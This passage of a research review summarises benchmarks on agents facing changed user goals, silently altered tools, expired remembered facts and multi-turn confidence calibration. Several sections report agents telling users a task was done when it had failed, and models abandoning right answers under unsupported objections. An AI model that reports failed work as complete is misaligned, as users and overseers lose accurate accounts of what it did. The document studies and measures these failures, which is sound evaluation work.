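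A cleaner test would keep the separate turns but replace each of the model's early answers with a neutral "noted". Most of the loss should disappear if the model relies too much on its own answers, but most should remain if the model misreads the user. A second test would keep the early answers but have the simulated user explicitly reject each wrong assumption, which should help most if Liu and colleagues are right.

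### When the user moves on to another goal

In all these conversations, the user wants the same thing throughout. If the goal changes, even an answer that was correct and complete can become useless.

Rana, Man and colleagues (2025), in *AgentChangeBench*, tested customer-service agents on 315 tasks in banking, retail and air travel. A simulated user works through a list of goals, such as proving their identity, reviewing transactions and disputing a charge. The user moves on when the agent has done something helpful, or after four turns on the same goal, and often announces the change openly. If change number s comes at turn τₛ, the benchmark records three delays:

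ackₛ = (first later turn in which the agent acknowledges the new goal) − τₛ

toolₛ = (first later turn in which it calls a relevant tool) − τₛ

outcomeₛ = (first later turn in which it achieves the new goal) − τₛ

If the goal changes at turn 10, and the agent acknowledges this at turn 12, calls a relevant tool at turn 13 and finishes at turn 15, the delays are 2, 3 and 5 turns. A delay is infinite if the event never happens. The agent has "recovered" from a change if it ever acknowledges the new goal and doesn't transfer the user to a human.

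| Share of goal changes recovered | Airline | Retail | Banking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.2% | 88.0% | 79.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 79.2% | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | – | 53.5% | 57.7% |

The airline and retail figures are for the tasks written for this benchmark. The abstract also gives 48.6% for Gemini on airline tasks, but according to an appendix, the researchers lacked the credits to measure Gemini's performance on those tasks.

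An agent counts as having recovered once it acknowledges the new goal, for example by saying "Sure, let's dispute that charge", whatever it does next. On the retail tasks, GPT-4o recovered from 88% of the changes, but its average task score was 51%, even with partial credit, and 89% of its tool calls counted as redundant. A transfer to a human counts as a failure even if it is sensible. In one published example, the agent tries to file a dispute and gets an error. The user then asks about limits on wire transfers, and the agent hands the user over to a human because it has no way to look up the limits.

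That example also shows that many of the changes add a goal without replacing one. The user asks for an unlocked card and a dispute in the first message, and still wants the card unlocked when the conversation turns to the dispute. High recovery rates on such tasks give little indication of whether an agent would drop a goal the user no longer has.

### Testing an answer against the old goal

Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Oracle Communication*, look for that failure in conversations where a simulated user may change the goal without announcing it. One shopping task is to buy wide-leg, regular-fit, tummy-control jeans in black, size 3X-Large, for under $20. The opening request leaves something out or gets something wrong, for example by asking for jeans that fit the user's budget without naming a price. During the conversation, the user may then add a condition (faux fur),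 drop one (the size), change one (black to grey), or decide to buy something else. From then on, the user answers questions and judges products by the new goal.

The agent can ask only a limited number of questions. In the default setting, the user starts with 10 points of patience and loses 2 for each question and 4 for each rejected product.

Their staleness measure applies when the agent's final answer fails after a change that altered which answers are right. The software tests that answer against the goal that the latest such change replaced, and counts the failure as stale if the answer would have satisfied the old goal. For example, if the user has switched from black jeans to grey, black jeans that meet every other condition are a stale failure. Black jeans in the wrong size are an ordinary failure because they satisfy neither goal.

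On the shopping tasks, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the underlying model, an agent that never asked questions had a staleness score of 9.69, where lower is better. Ten agents that could ask, using various methods, scored between 4.43 and 8.54. Belief Graph, the method that scored 4.43, also had the lowest overall success rate, at 45.6% compared with 52.5% for the agent that never asked. An agent can therefore get a low staleness score because it fails in other ways, so the score has to be read together with the success rate after a goal change. That rate was 45.9% for the agent that never asked, 40.8% for Belief Graph, and 53.3% for the best method.

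The measure misses some stale assumptions. An agent that keeps the old colour and has also misunderstood the size fails both the old and new goals, so its failure doesn't count as stale. Other answers do count as stale but are hardly the agent's fault. The simulation applies any due change just before it checks a product, so the goal can change after the agent has made its choice. In the default setting, the user also hints at what is wrong with a rejected product only 30% of the time.

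Zhang, Chao and colleagues also examined 16,596 sessions from a deployed agent platform. Among the sessions on which their two judges agreed, 23.7% showed a mismatch between what the user said and what the user wanted. This figure includes sessions in which the user left out details from the start, so it doesn't show how often goals change silently. Outsiders can't check it because company policy prevents releasing the data.

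### Assumptions that nobody voices

These experiments measured models' success but not their confidence. Liu and colleagues write that models confidently answer the wrong question, but they did not measure confidence.

Suppose a request leaves out four details, the model guesses each one correctly 80% of the time, and it would solve the complete task 90% of the time. If the guesses are independent, all four are right in 0.8⁴ = 41% of cases, so calibrated confidence in the answer would be about 37%. A confidence of 90% would be calibrated only if all the guesses were right. The difference between the two figures grows with every detail the user leaves out.

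Lowering the figure to 37% would make the model calibrated, but the user still wouldn't know what to fix. The user typically has details the model lacks and can correct the model's assumption only if it is visible. A bare percentage doesn't show the assumption. If the model answers "Three hours, if none of the snowballs melt," anyone who knows about the melting will object. The simulated user in Laban and colleagues' experiment occasionally objected in this way without instructions to do so, for instance by asking for a different sort order.

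The same applies when the user's own goal has changed. Someone who now prefers grey jeans may not think to say so, especially if they don't remember mentioning black. If the agent lists its conditions before buying (black, 3X-Large, under $20), the user can notice that the color is out of date. Otherwise, they may not find out that the agent ordered black until the jeans arrive.

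## Silent changes in tools and surroundings

A tool can change without the user or the agent knowing, whereas a user who switches from black jeans to grey ones at least knows that something has changed. An agent that has used a calendar service all week has good reason to call it the same way today. But if the service renamed a field overnight, the agent will find out only if it checks or a call fails.

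Real services often accept a wrong call without returning an error. *SilentProbe* (2026) tested commercial services that agents use as tools. One people-search service received a company-size filter in the wrong format, ignored it, and returned 160,884 records with the usual success code. Most were outside the requested range. *Experience Rot* points out that conventions also differ between interfaces. In the to-do app Todoist, priority 1 is the highest in some interfaces and the lowest in others, so a call written for one convention is still valid under the other but has the opposite meaning.

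Agents depend heavily on error messages to notice faults in their tools. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), researchers planted faults in the tools of six models over 1,920 trials. Agents treated the fault as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool reported an error, and in 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials without any fault, so in some of the 58.8%, they may have reported a problem without detecting the fault.

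### Out-of-date experience compared with none

*Experience Rot* measures how an agent's past use of a tool affects its behavior after the tool changes. The researchers built a calendar, a task list and a mail client, each in two versions that differ in one detail. An agent first completes a task on one version, such as scheduling an event for Frank and Paul by putting their names in a field called "attendees". Only successful attempts count, so every experienced agent has made a call that worked. The user then asks for a second event, with Grace and Erin.

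For some agents, the service is unchanged (valid experience). For others, the researchers have switched to the version that calls the field "guests" (out-of-date experience). A third group gets only the second request (no experience). The researchers run each change in both directions, so neither version has an advantage.

When a call is outdated, the service ignores the unknown field, stores the event without participants, and sends the same reply it would send to a correct call. The agent can discover this by searching the current documentation before the call or by reading the stored event afterwards.

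| What changed, and where the agent could find it | No experience | Valid experience | Out-of-date experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of a number, not documented | 63% | 100% | 23% |
| Meaning of a number, in the documentation | 88% | 100% | 42% |
| Field or value, in the documentation only | 100% | 100% | 26% |
| Field or value, also in the tool definition | 100% | 100% | 49% |

The top row shows the condition with incomplete documentation, where a priority runs from 1 to 4 but nothing explains which end is higher. Agents without experience follow convention here, and they succeeded in every run where January was month 1 but in 40% of runs where it was month 0. Experience helps a lot in this condition while it is valid, but after the change, every experienced agent began by writing the old value.

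The bottom row is harder to explain, because the definition in the agent's context already lists "guests". In one run with a similar change, GLM-5.3-Flash noticed that a field was missing from the definition and used it anyway: "The tool accepted duration_minutes before. I'll do the same."

Experienced agents rarely checked the documentation before writing. When only the documentation listed the fields, every agent without experience searched it first, but at most 6% of experienced agents did so in any condition, whether or not their experience was still valid. Old documentation left in the conversation can't explain this, because in most runs with a renamed or restructured field, the agent had never looked at the documentation during the first task. Agents still repeated the old field in 61% of those runs.

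Success rates varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. With incomplete documentation and out-of-date experience, Qwen3.8-Flash succeeded in 93% of runs and GLM-5.3-Flash in 40%, while the other four models succeeded in 2% or fewer. Qwen initially made the same mistake as the others, but it read back the stored result after every write and usually corrected the mistake.

More experience made the problem worse. With complete documentation, success after a change fell from 46% with one earlier task to 33% with three and 26% with ten. The problem also appeared when the experience reached the agent through a memory file, retrieved notes or a saved script, but the losses were 20 to 30 percentage points, compared with 53 when the earlier task was in the conversation.

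Relying on experience can still be sensible if tools rarely change. Suppose a share *r* of tools has changed since the agent last used them. With incomplete documentation, an experienced agent succeeds with probability

(1 − r) · 1.00 + r · 0.23 = 1 − 0.77r

The experienced agent's average success rate is higher than the 63% of an agent without experience as long as *r* is below about 48%. If 5% of tools have changed, the experienced agent succeeds 96% of the time. A stated confidence of 96% would be calibrated on average but 73 points too high for the tools that changed. When the tool definition already lists the new field, agents without experience always succeed, so relying on memory doesn't improve accuracy, however many tools have changed.

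### What agents report after a change

Agents almost always reported their failures as successes. With complete documentation, 347 of the 348 failed runs with out-of-date experience ended with a message that the task was done. MiniMax-M3, for example, told the user that it had scheduled an event with Paul and Maya, but the stored event had no participants. With incomplete documentation, 405 of 438 failed runs ended with a claim of success, and only 12 included a message telling the user that the write had not taken effect. The researchers identified claims of success by searching for words such as "scheduled" and "updated", so the counts could be slightly off.

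Nobody asked these agents for a probability, but we can still work out how often they were right when they reported "done". With complete documentation, about 217 of 565 runs with out-of-date experience succeeded. Even if every successful run ended with "done", only 217 of the 564 reports of "done" were right, or 38%. With valid experience, essentially every such report was right. After a change, the report separates successes from failures no better than guessing, with an AUROC of about 0.5.

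The text agents produce before the first write also gives little indication of whether their experience is out of date. Among runs with any text at that point, 24% referred to the earlier task when the experience was valid and 25% when it was out of date. In one failed run, MiniMax-M3 wrote, "I already know from the previous request that the highest priority is 'urgent'". That value was correct at the time of the earlier request, but the service had since replaced it.

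When a number, such as a priority level, changes meaning but the tool's definition stays the same, an agent that doesn't check has no sign of the change, so its wording and confidence can't reflect whether the meaning changed. Either way, it could still tell the user that it set the priority to 1 because 1 was the highest last time.

### What the remedies achieve and cost

The researchers tried several ways to prevent the failure in agents with out-of-date experience. In this table, "model calls" means the average number of times the agent ran the model to complete the task.

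| Remedy | Success, complete documentation | Model calls | Success, incomplete documentation | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 4.0 | 23% | 4.8 |
| Version number and update notice | 50% | 3.9 | – | – |
| "Read the documentation first", in the system prompt | 29% | 4.0 | – | – |
| The same instruction, in the user's request | 99% | 3.7 | 25% | 5.1 |
| The documentation itself, in the user's request | 99% | 2.9 | – | – |
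| "Read back the result and correct it" | 91% | 6.5 | 69% | 10.6 |
| Every write returns the stored record | 79% | 4.6 | – | – |

Announcing the update barely helped, even though the notice gave a date and pointed to the documentation. Being told that a service has changed isn't enough for an agent to determine whether the change affects its next call, and most agents didn't check.

The instruction to read the documentation helped only when it was placed next to the request. In the system prompt, which holds an agent's standing instructions, it lowered success. Agents followed it there in 98% of first tasks but only 4% of second ones. They may have considered it already fulfilled. In one run, GLM-5.3-Flash wrote that it already knew the format from its previous search. When nothing has changed, placing the instruction in the request raises model calls from 2.9 to 3.6 and input text by 40%.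 When the documentation didn't contain the answer, all agents searched it, but success barely changed.

Reading back the result was the only remedy that worked with both kinds of documentation, but it took more than twice as many model calls as a run with valid experience. Agents usually still wrote the old value first, then saw the error and fixed it. This depends on a read tool that shows the result in plain terms, as the task service did by returning "Highest" or "Lowest". If it had returned only the number 1, an agent that believed 1 was the highest would have taken its mistake for a success. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, a prompt to check after each call didn't close the gap between announced and silent faults, perhaps because rechecking a plausible wrong value doesn't help much without an independent way to test it.

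A service can also return the stored record automatically after every write. This helped, but in 59 of the 77 runs that still failed, the agent received a record showing the mistake and did not write again. When agents chose on their own to read back the result, they corrected an outdated call in 94 of 97 runs. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the 97 runs came mainly from models that habitually check their work.

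### Histories written by researchers

Studies of agent memory often give the agent a history that researchers wrote, instead of having it do the earlier task itself. *Experience Rot* shows that this can hide most of the problem. After a change, agents succeeded 88% of the time when the written history included a step that read back the result, compared with 46% when they had done the earlier task themselves. Agents given this history copied the step along with the outdated call, and read back their results in 84% of runs instead of 30%. When the written history left out the step, agents succeeded 58% of the time.

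The experiment is limited to six small, fast or open models and includes no Claude or GPT flagship. The services are small and artificial, each changes in only one detail, and the agents run in a very simple loop. In the runs with incomplete documentation, which the researchers did not preregister, the first request explicitly stated what the number meant. Agents might rely less on a meaning they had worked out by trial.

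Flagship models share some of these habits. *EngiWorld* (2026) tested agents on engineering software without changing the tools. GPT-5.6 Sol ended 87% of its failed runs by declaring the work complete, and Claude Opus 5 did so in 74% of its failed runs. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on desktop work. It describes agents that missed a chat message overriding an earlier purchasing rule, and others that acted on a screen that had already changed. These results make it likely that flagship models would also report some outdated tool calls as successes, but neither benchmark measures how often.

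### Seeing a change without revising a belief

An agent can miss a change because it never sees the evidence, or because it sees the evidence and keeps its old belief. Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026) studied the second problem in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, using agents doing household tasks in text-based simulations. In one example, the agent sees a knife on the countertop and then plans to keep looking for a knife. The environment behaves normally in these cases, so they show how agents handle unexpected evidence but don't show how agents handle a changed tool.

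To measure belief, the researchers stopped an agent partway through a task and added a yes-or-no question, such as "Is the key currently in the box?" They compared the raw scores (logits) that the model gave to "yes" and "no" as its next word, and subtracted the difference it showed for the same question without any history:

β = [ℓ(yes | history) − ℓ(no | history)] − [ℓ(yes | no history) − ℓ(no | no history)]

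They then multiplied β by +1 if the right answer was yes and by −1 if it was no. The result is positive when the belief is right and negative when it is wrong, and a larger magnitude means a firmer belief. For example, suppose the score for "yes" is 1.5 lower than for "no" with the history, and 0.5 higher without it. Then β is −2, and if the right answer is yes, the agent holds a fairly firm wrong belief. This measure of confidence comes from token probabilities, and the researchers didn't test whether it was calibrated.

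They collected 100 cases in which the agent's next thought ignored what it had just observed, and measured the belief at three points:

1. Before the action, the agent had no strong belief either way.
2. After the action, but before the agent saw its result, the belief was firmly wrong.
3. After the agent saw the result, the belief moved slightly towards the truth but was still wrong.

Wang and colleagues call this belief inertia. The agent seems to form an expectation as soon as it acts, and it then keeps that expectation despite what it observes. When the researchers cut the history to the last two turns, 95% of the cases persisted, so a long context doesn't explain the failure. Adding a correct description of the surroundings corrected the agents' beliefs and helped them succeed more often.

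The third measurement was very likely to show a wrong belief, because the researchers chose cases in which the agent's next thought was wrong, and in a separate check their probe agreed with the next thought more than 90% of the time. The second measurement is more informative because it shows when the wrong belief appears. The added description doesn't fully separate seeing the crucial fact from revising the belief, because it repeats that fact in plainer words and may just make it easier to notice.

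*Experience Rot* contains both kinds of failure. Some agents get only "accepted" and never look further, so they have no evidence of their mistake. Others receive a stored event that lists no participants, but stop without using that evidence. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) also reports belief inertia in agents that kept testing ideas earlier results had ruled out, after some of their tools swapped names between tasks. Completion fell from 93% to 3%, but the test also added random time-outs and strict step limits, so the new names can't account for the whole drop.

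As a remedy, Wang and colleagues had agents write down what they expected an action to do, compare this with what happened, and update a short description of their surroundings. For DeepSeek V3.2 agents that already reasoned before each action, the method raised the success rate by 0.7 to 3.1 percentage points. Small models trained to use the method gained more, about 10 points on average. In one comparison, the method also used fewer tokens per task because the short description replaced the full history. However, by the paper's formula, the agent already has the new observation when it writes down what it expected, which weakens the explanation that the agent detects a surprise.

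### Remembered facts that have expired

Assistants also remember facts about their users, and those facts can expire without anyone saying so. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, wrote 400 scenarios of this kind. In one, a user mentions cycling to work every day and, months later, asks how to recover from a broken leg. The user never says that the cycling has stopped. The researchers hid the two conversations among many unrelated ones, up to 150,000 tokens in total, and tested each model in three ways:

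- They asked directly whether the user still cycles to work.
- They made a request that assumes so ("Since the user rides a bike every day, can you create a maintenance plan?").
- They asked for a commute plan without mentioning either cycling or the injury.

In half the scenarios, the new information is about the same fact as the old information. For example, a user who lived in Seattle sets up utilities for a flat in Portland. In the other half, which includes the cycling case, the new information is about a different fact that affects the old one.

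| Test | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-27B | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same fact: direct question | 35.0% | 76.0% | 92.0% |
| Same fact: request that assumes the old state | 2.0% | 4.0% | 30.0% |
| Same fact: ordinary request | 29.0% | 39.0% | 71.0% |
| Linked fact: direct question | 9.0% | 42.0% | 69.0% |
| Linked fact: request that assumes the old state | 2.0% | 3.5% | 14.0% |
| Linked fact: ordinary request | 17.0% | 23.0% | 55.0% |
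| Average | 15.7% | 31.3% | 55.2% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the ordinary models tested, though companies have since released stronger ones. It usually recognised an outdated fact when asked about it directly, but often accepted the same fact when a request relied on it. Asking a model separately about an assumption is therefore a poor way to tell whether its advice depends on that assumption. The same problem could affect confidence. For example, a model might give a low probability that the user still cycles, then plan a cycling commute without mentioning that doubt.

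Some of the failures are debatable. A request that assumes daily cycling is also the most recent evidence about the user's injured leg, which may have healed. The best response would make the plan and state the assumption: "This assumes you are riding again after your injury." Such a reply would probably pass, because the judging model checks whether the reply shows awareness of the conflict and of the user's new situation. The benchmark also treats some weak evidence as conclusive. In one scenario, a scorpion in the user's boot and relentless dry heat are supposed to show that the user no longer lives in Portland, but the user could be on holiday. A calibrated model would assign a lower probability to the old address without ruling it out.

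Adding a memory system often didn't help. Chao and colleagues found that one such system, LightMem, retrieved the new information in 77.5% of the cases where the question mentioned the old fact. But when new information came in, LightMem recalled related old entries and marked only 3.3% of them as needing an update, so both versions stayed in memory. A prototype that checks for expired entries as soon as new information arrives raised GPT-4o-mini's average score from 8.7% to 68.0%. The prototype did much better than Gemini on requests that assume the old state, but worse on ordinary requests.

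Stating the change openly doesn't solve the problem either. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term state drift for cases where an agent acts on an outdated or incomplete version of a relevant fact that is in its context. On an existing memory test whose prompts contained all the necessary evidence, DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed 36 of 306 questions, and judging models from two companies both attributed 16 of the failures to state drift. Human annotators tended to attribute fewer failures to it, so the true share is probably lower.

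Fan and colleagues then built their own benchmark of 234 long conversations that state both the changes and the links between facts. As a simplified example, suppose a team needs one reviewer for every 400 annotations, so it plans four reviewers for 1,600. Later the total drops to 1,200. The team now needs three reviewers, but the conversation has only mentioned four. With the whole conversation in its context, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 14.9% of questions correctly and gave the specific wrong answer that the benchmark was designed to elicit on 64.0%. GPT-5.4 Nano, the best model given the full conversation, got 27.7% right. The researchers designed most of the conversations to mislead a model that doesn't keep track of such changes, so these figures don't estimate everyday error rates.

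A fairly simple change to the prompt helped. Before answering, the model lists every value that each relevant fact has had, in order and with turn numbers. It then applies a few rules, such as preferring later values and recalculating anything that depends on a changed value. On 60 of the conversations, this raised the score of DeepSeek-V4-Flash with a keyword-search memory from 21.7% to 70.0%. With an equally long prompt that only asked it to write out relevant information, the model scored 48.3%, so more than half of the gain came from gathering the facts before answering. Scores were lower with a summary written without knowledge of the question than with no summary.

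Fan and colleagues scored the model's answers but not its confidence in them. However, the user can also see from the written list which value an answer depends on.

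## Confidence from one turn to the next

Most of the experiments described so far measured whether the model's answers were right after a change, but not how confident it was in them. Two studies measured both at every turn of a conversation. In the study by Zhang, Li and colleagues, users object without giving evidence, and in the one by Zhang, Yang and colleagues, users supply one clue after another.

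### Calibration at a single turn

A conversation of five turns yields five answers and five confidence figures. Zhang, Li and colleagues define ECE@T as the ordinary expected calibration error, computed only from the answers given at turn T:

ECE@T = Σₖ (|Bₜₖ| / |Dₜ|) · |acc(Bₜₖ) − conf(Bₜₖ)|

Dₜ is the set of answers at turn t, and Bₜₖ contains the answers in that set that fall into confidence bin k. ECE@D is the version of the metric that pools all turns. A model that is calibrated at every turn is provably also calibrated on the pooled answers, but the reverse doesn't hold, because errors at different turns can cancel out.

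In the experiment, a model answers a factual question in at most four words. The user then sends one of eight objections, chosen at random. Some only express doubt ("Are you certain about that?"), some appeal to the majority or insult the model, and one proposes an alternative answer. With confidence taken from token probabilities, the calibration error changed as follows, in percentage points:

| Model | TriviaQA, turn 1 → turn 2 | SciQ | Natural Questions |
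|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.43 → 26.41 | 7.32 → 21.56 | 24.12 → 34.97 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.10 → 33.38 | 12.09 → 24.16 | 34.11 → 49.51 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10.20 → 15.46 | 15.02 → 21.08 | 22.43 → 26.15 |

(For Llama on Natural Questions, the paper's text gives a rise of 10.30 points, but the values in its table differ by 10.85.)

Llama became overconfident after a single objection, which lowered its accuracy without lowering its confidence to match. Its pooled error on TriviaQA was only 9.36, so anyone looking at ECE@D alone would have missed most of the problem. The calibration error of the confidence Llama stated in words rose by about as much, from 21.96 to 41.72 points.

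The model went from a right answer to a wrong one in 23.7% of the conversations where its confidence, again measured by token probabilities, increased. A rise in confidence is therefore no reassurance that the answer is right. It would be a bad sign only if the model made this switch less often when its confidence fell.

In the main comparison, each conversation ends once the model changes its answer, so turn 3, for example, includes only conversations in which the model kept its answer at turn 2. A change in ECE@T from one turn to the next could come from this selection alone.

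They also took the answers from later turns and computed the model's confidence in them with only the original question in the context, leaving out the objections. For Llama, the error was then 8.13 points at turn 2 and 9.42 at turn 5, not much above the 7.56 at turn 1. So the model still had fairly good information about which answers were right, and the conversation distorted its measured confidence. Scoring an answer outside the conversation is therefore a way to undo the effect of objections that add no information, and it takes little computation. It would be a mistake after a real correction, though. If the user has just said that a file uses semicolons, a score computed without that message leaves out the fact that makes the new program right.

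### A probe trained on every turn

To repair the confidence figures, Zhang, Li and colleagues train a small network, called MTCal, that reads the language model's internal state and outputs a confidence:

1. They run conversations of up to five turns on 800 training questions, recording each answer's token-probability confidence and whether the answer was right.
2. For each turn separately, they sort the answers into bins by confidence and compute the share of right answers in each bin. That share becomes the target for every answer in the bin. If 50 answers at turn 2 had a confidence between 0.8 and 0.9 and 20 of them were right, all 50 get the target 0.4.
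3. They average the language model's last hidden states (the internal values from which it computes the next token) and feed the average into a two-layer network, which outputs a confidence *c*.
4. They train this network to minimise the average of (target − *c*)² over all turns and conversations. The language model itself stays as it was.

The targets are needed because nobody can train directly on ECE@T. The training method needs a quantity that changes smoothly, but sorting answers into bins makes ECE@T change in jumps.

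On TriviaQA, MTCal reduced Llama's error to 5.04 points at turn 1 and 2.31 at turn 2. The error at both turns stayed below 10 points for all three models on all three datasets. When the researchers trained the same kind of network to reduce the error pooled across turns, instead of using separate bins for each turn, Llama's error at turn 2 was still 21.29 points.

MTCal improves the average level of confidence more clearly than it separates right answers from wrong ones. With MTCal, Llama's Brier score on TriviaQA fell from 22.17 to 20.01 (lower is better, and always saying 50% would score 25). The paper doesn't report AUROC, which would show how well the method separates right answers from wrong ones. MTCal also needs access to the model's hidden states, so outsiders can't use it on proprietary models. It gives only one confidence figure per reply, however many claims the reply contains.

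In a published example, the user asks for the first monarch of the House of Lancaster. The model answers Henry IV, and MTCal assigns a confidence of 0.65. The user objects twice, the model keeps its answer, and the confidence rises to 0.69 and then 0.75. When the model switches to Henry of Grosmont, it drops to 0.44. These changes are appropriate here, but the probe learned this pattern from conversations in which the objections carried almost no evidence and changing the answer was usually a mistake. When a user's correction is right, a probe trained this way could well raise its confidence in the old answer and give the revised one a lower score. Zhang, Li and colleagues found that MTCal still did well on other sets of questions, but they did not test it with other kinds of user.

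### Choosing words by confidence

The same researchers use MTCal's confidence to make models harder to talk out of right answers. Their method, ConfChat, changes how the model picks each token:

1. It takes the five most probable next tokens.
2. It adds each one to the text in turn, and reads off MTCal's confidence *c*.
3. It scores the token as *s* = 0.4*p* + 0.6*c*, where *p* is its ordinary probability.
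4. At the first turn, it picks the token with the highest score and keeps the list of candidates.
5. At later turns, it scores a new list of candidates. A token that was also on the first turn's list gets the sum of its two scores, and the token with the highest total wins.

In a made-up example, a model is asked for the capital of Australia. At the first turn, "Canberra" scores 0.76 and "Sydney" 0.22. After the user objects, "Canberra" scores 0.48 and "Sydney" 0.54. Adding the scores from both turns gives 1.24 for "Canberra" and 0.76 for "Sydney", so the model keeps its answer.

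ConfChat raised first-turn accuracy by 1.30% on average, and accuracy stayed fairly stable over later rounds of objections. It did better than a prompt warning the model about manipulative users and better than CARG, an earlier method that writes the model's confidence into the conversation. ConfChat requires more computation because the model has to evaluate five candidates at every step.

The sum in the last step always favours the model's first answer. If "Sydney" had been the first answer and the user had been right to object, the sum would have favoured the wrong answer. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, a 2026 paper on this danger, therefore counts cases where a model gives up a right answer when the user offers no new information separately from cases where it corrects a wrong answer when the user supplies relevant evidence. ConfChat's results come from conversations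 full of unsupported objections, so they give little evidence about whether a model using it could still accept a correction.

### When every turn adds information

Zhang, Yang and colleagues built conversations in which confidence should rise. One language model gave a helpful hint about a secret object or city at each turn, and another guessed the answer and reported whether other answers would still fit. The dialogue ended when the guess was right and the guesser reported that nothing else fit. The researchers discarded dialogues that never reached that point. They then tested other models on the same hints in the same order, using 1,848 turns about 226 objects and 1,625 turns about 223 cities. They also used two sets of quiz questions where a single answer fits from the start but the clues get easier, for example from obscure jazz arrangements to the musician who made *Giant Steps*.

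Because the dialogues differ in length, turn 3 can be nearly the end of one and an early stage of another. The researchers therefore convert turn *i* of a dialogue with *L* turns into an information level *i*/*L*, group the turns into B levels, and compute

InfoECE = (1/B) Σ |acc_b − conf_b|

where acc_b and conf_b are the average accuracy and confidence at level *b*. To check whether confidence rises, they use Kendall's τ. It compares every pair of turns in a dialogue:

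τ = (pairs in which confidence rises − pairs in which it falls) / all pairs

If a model gives 50%, 60%, 55% and 70% over four turns, confidence rises in five of the six pairs of turns and falls in one, so τ is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. If confidence stays constant, τ is 0.

The larger models got these results on the city game, where their guesses were right 19% (Llama) and 16% (Qwen) of the time on average:

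| Measure of confidence | Llama 3.1 70B, InfoECE | τ | Qwen2.5 72B, InfoECE | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated | 65.52 | 0.17 | 67.04 | 0.53 |
| Stated after reasoning | 70.16 | 0.18 | 64.63 | 0.79 |
| Self-consistency | 56.88 | 0.03 | 68.93 | 0.13 |
| P(True) | 79.97 | 0.03 | 57.56 | 0.55 |
| P(Sufficient) | 5.27 | 0.82 | 28.32 | 0.84 |

P(Sufficient), the estimated probability that the clues leave the model's answer as the only possible one, clearly does best here. But this differs from the probability that the answer is right. If four cities fit the clues equally well, a guess has a 25% chance of being right, while the probability that the clues are sufficient should be close to zero. Since the models were usually wrong in this game, a measure that tends to be low had an advantage. On the quiz questions, where Llama 70B was right about half the time, P(Sufficient) had a smaller lead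 over self-consistency on one set (11.52 against 15.91) and did worse than self-consistency on the other.

InfoECE is also less strict than ECE@T, because it groups answers by how much information the model has rather than by its confidence. Suppose that at the halfway point a model gives 90% confidence on half its answers, all of them wrong, and 10% on the other half, all of them right. Average confidence and average accuracy are both 50%, so InfoECE is zero, even though every confidence figure is badly misleading. ECE@T would be 90 points.

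### Empty turns and summaries

Confidence that rises over a conversation may reflect the growing number of turns instead of the growing evidence. The placebo turns, such as a question about whether the city has buildings, help to tell these apart when set beside the real hints. For Qwen2.5 72B on the city game, average confidence moved like this:

| | Before | After an empty turn | After the real hint |
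|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 51.98 | 66.59 | 81.25 |
| P(Sufficient) | 64.96 | 53.16 | 51.98 |

The 14.61-point rise in P(True) after an empty turn was half as large as the rise after the real hint. For this model, P(Sufficient) fell by about as much after a real hint as after an empty turn, so it didn't track information either. P(Sufficient) worked better with Llama 3.1 70B, rising from 14.27 to 27.58 after a real hint and falling to 2.97 after an empty turn. Zhang, Yang and colleagues count that fall as a success, but an empty turn gives no reason to become less sure, so the fall is still a calibration error, if a fairly harmless one. Across all models, games and measures, an empty turn changed confidence significantly in 18 of 40 comparisons.

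They also replaced the dialogue with a short summary of the clues. Accuracy changed by less than one point on average, but confidence changed a lot. For Qwen2.5 7B on the object game, P(Sufficient) dropped from 63.13 to 13.23. The model was right about a quarter of the time, so it was far too confident with the dialogue and somewhat too cautious with the summary. Stated confidence moved in both directions. On cities, it fell from 87.33 to 72.82 for Llama 8B and rose from 80.63 to 87.65 for Llama 70B.

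This matters for long tasks, because many systems summarise old conversation to save space. A confidence threshold that made sense before the summary may be useless afterwards, even though the user sees the same assistant working on the same problem with the same facts.

The stable accuracy seems to conflict with the large losses that Laban and colleagues found when instructions arrived in pieces. Zhang, Yang and colleagues suggest that this is because their tasks need less complicated reasoning. Their prompts also include the clues but none of the model's earlier guesses. If models lose accuracy in conversation mainly because they build on their old answers, they should lose little when those answers are left out.

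### When the user is right

Neither study includes a genuine correction, after which confidence should often fall. The clues never contradict each other, and the objections are empty or arbitrary.

Tran (2026) tests this more directly in *Not One Belief*. He asked Qwen2.5 7B 200 trivia questions and then varied only the user's next message. The user either asked again, agreed with the answer, rejected it and suggested a plausible wrong one, or rejected it and gave the right one. The model's accuracy before this message was 59.5%. The last three columns give the average change in confidence, in percentage points.

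| User's message | Accuracy afterwards | Stated confidence | Token probabilities | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Answer again" | 57.0% | −10 | +14 | +1 |
| Agreement | 56.5% | −10 | +14 | 0 |
| Rejection with a wrong answer | 44.5% | −17 | +2 | −26 |
| Rejection with the right answer | 84.5% | −15 | +9 | 0 |

Stated confidence fell by almost the same amount whether the user was right or wrong, and it fell even when the user agreed, so it seems to respond to the user speaking again. Token probabilities rose in every row, including the one where accuracy fell by 15 points, perhaps because a phrase is easier for a model to repeat once it is in the context. P(True) did best, dropping by 85 points on the answers that the user talked the model out of and rising by 15 on the answers that the user corrected.

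The fall in stated confidence is specific to this model. In Phi-4, a Microsoft model, stated confidence rose on all four messages. The disagreement between the measures does carry over to other models. Tran's work is also mostly exploratory, and he tested small, older open models. Both hypotheses he preregistered for his pilot failed.

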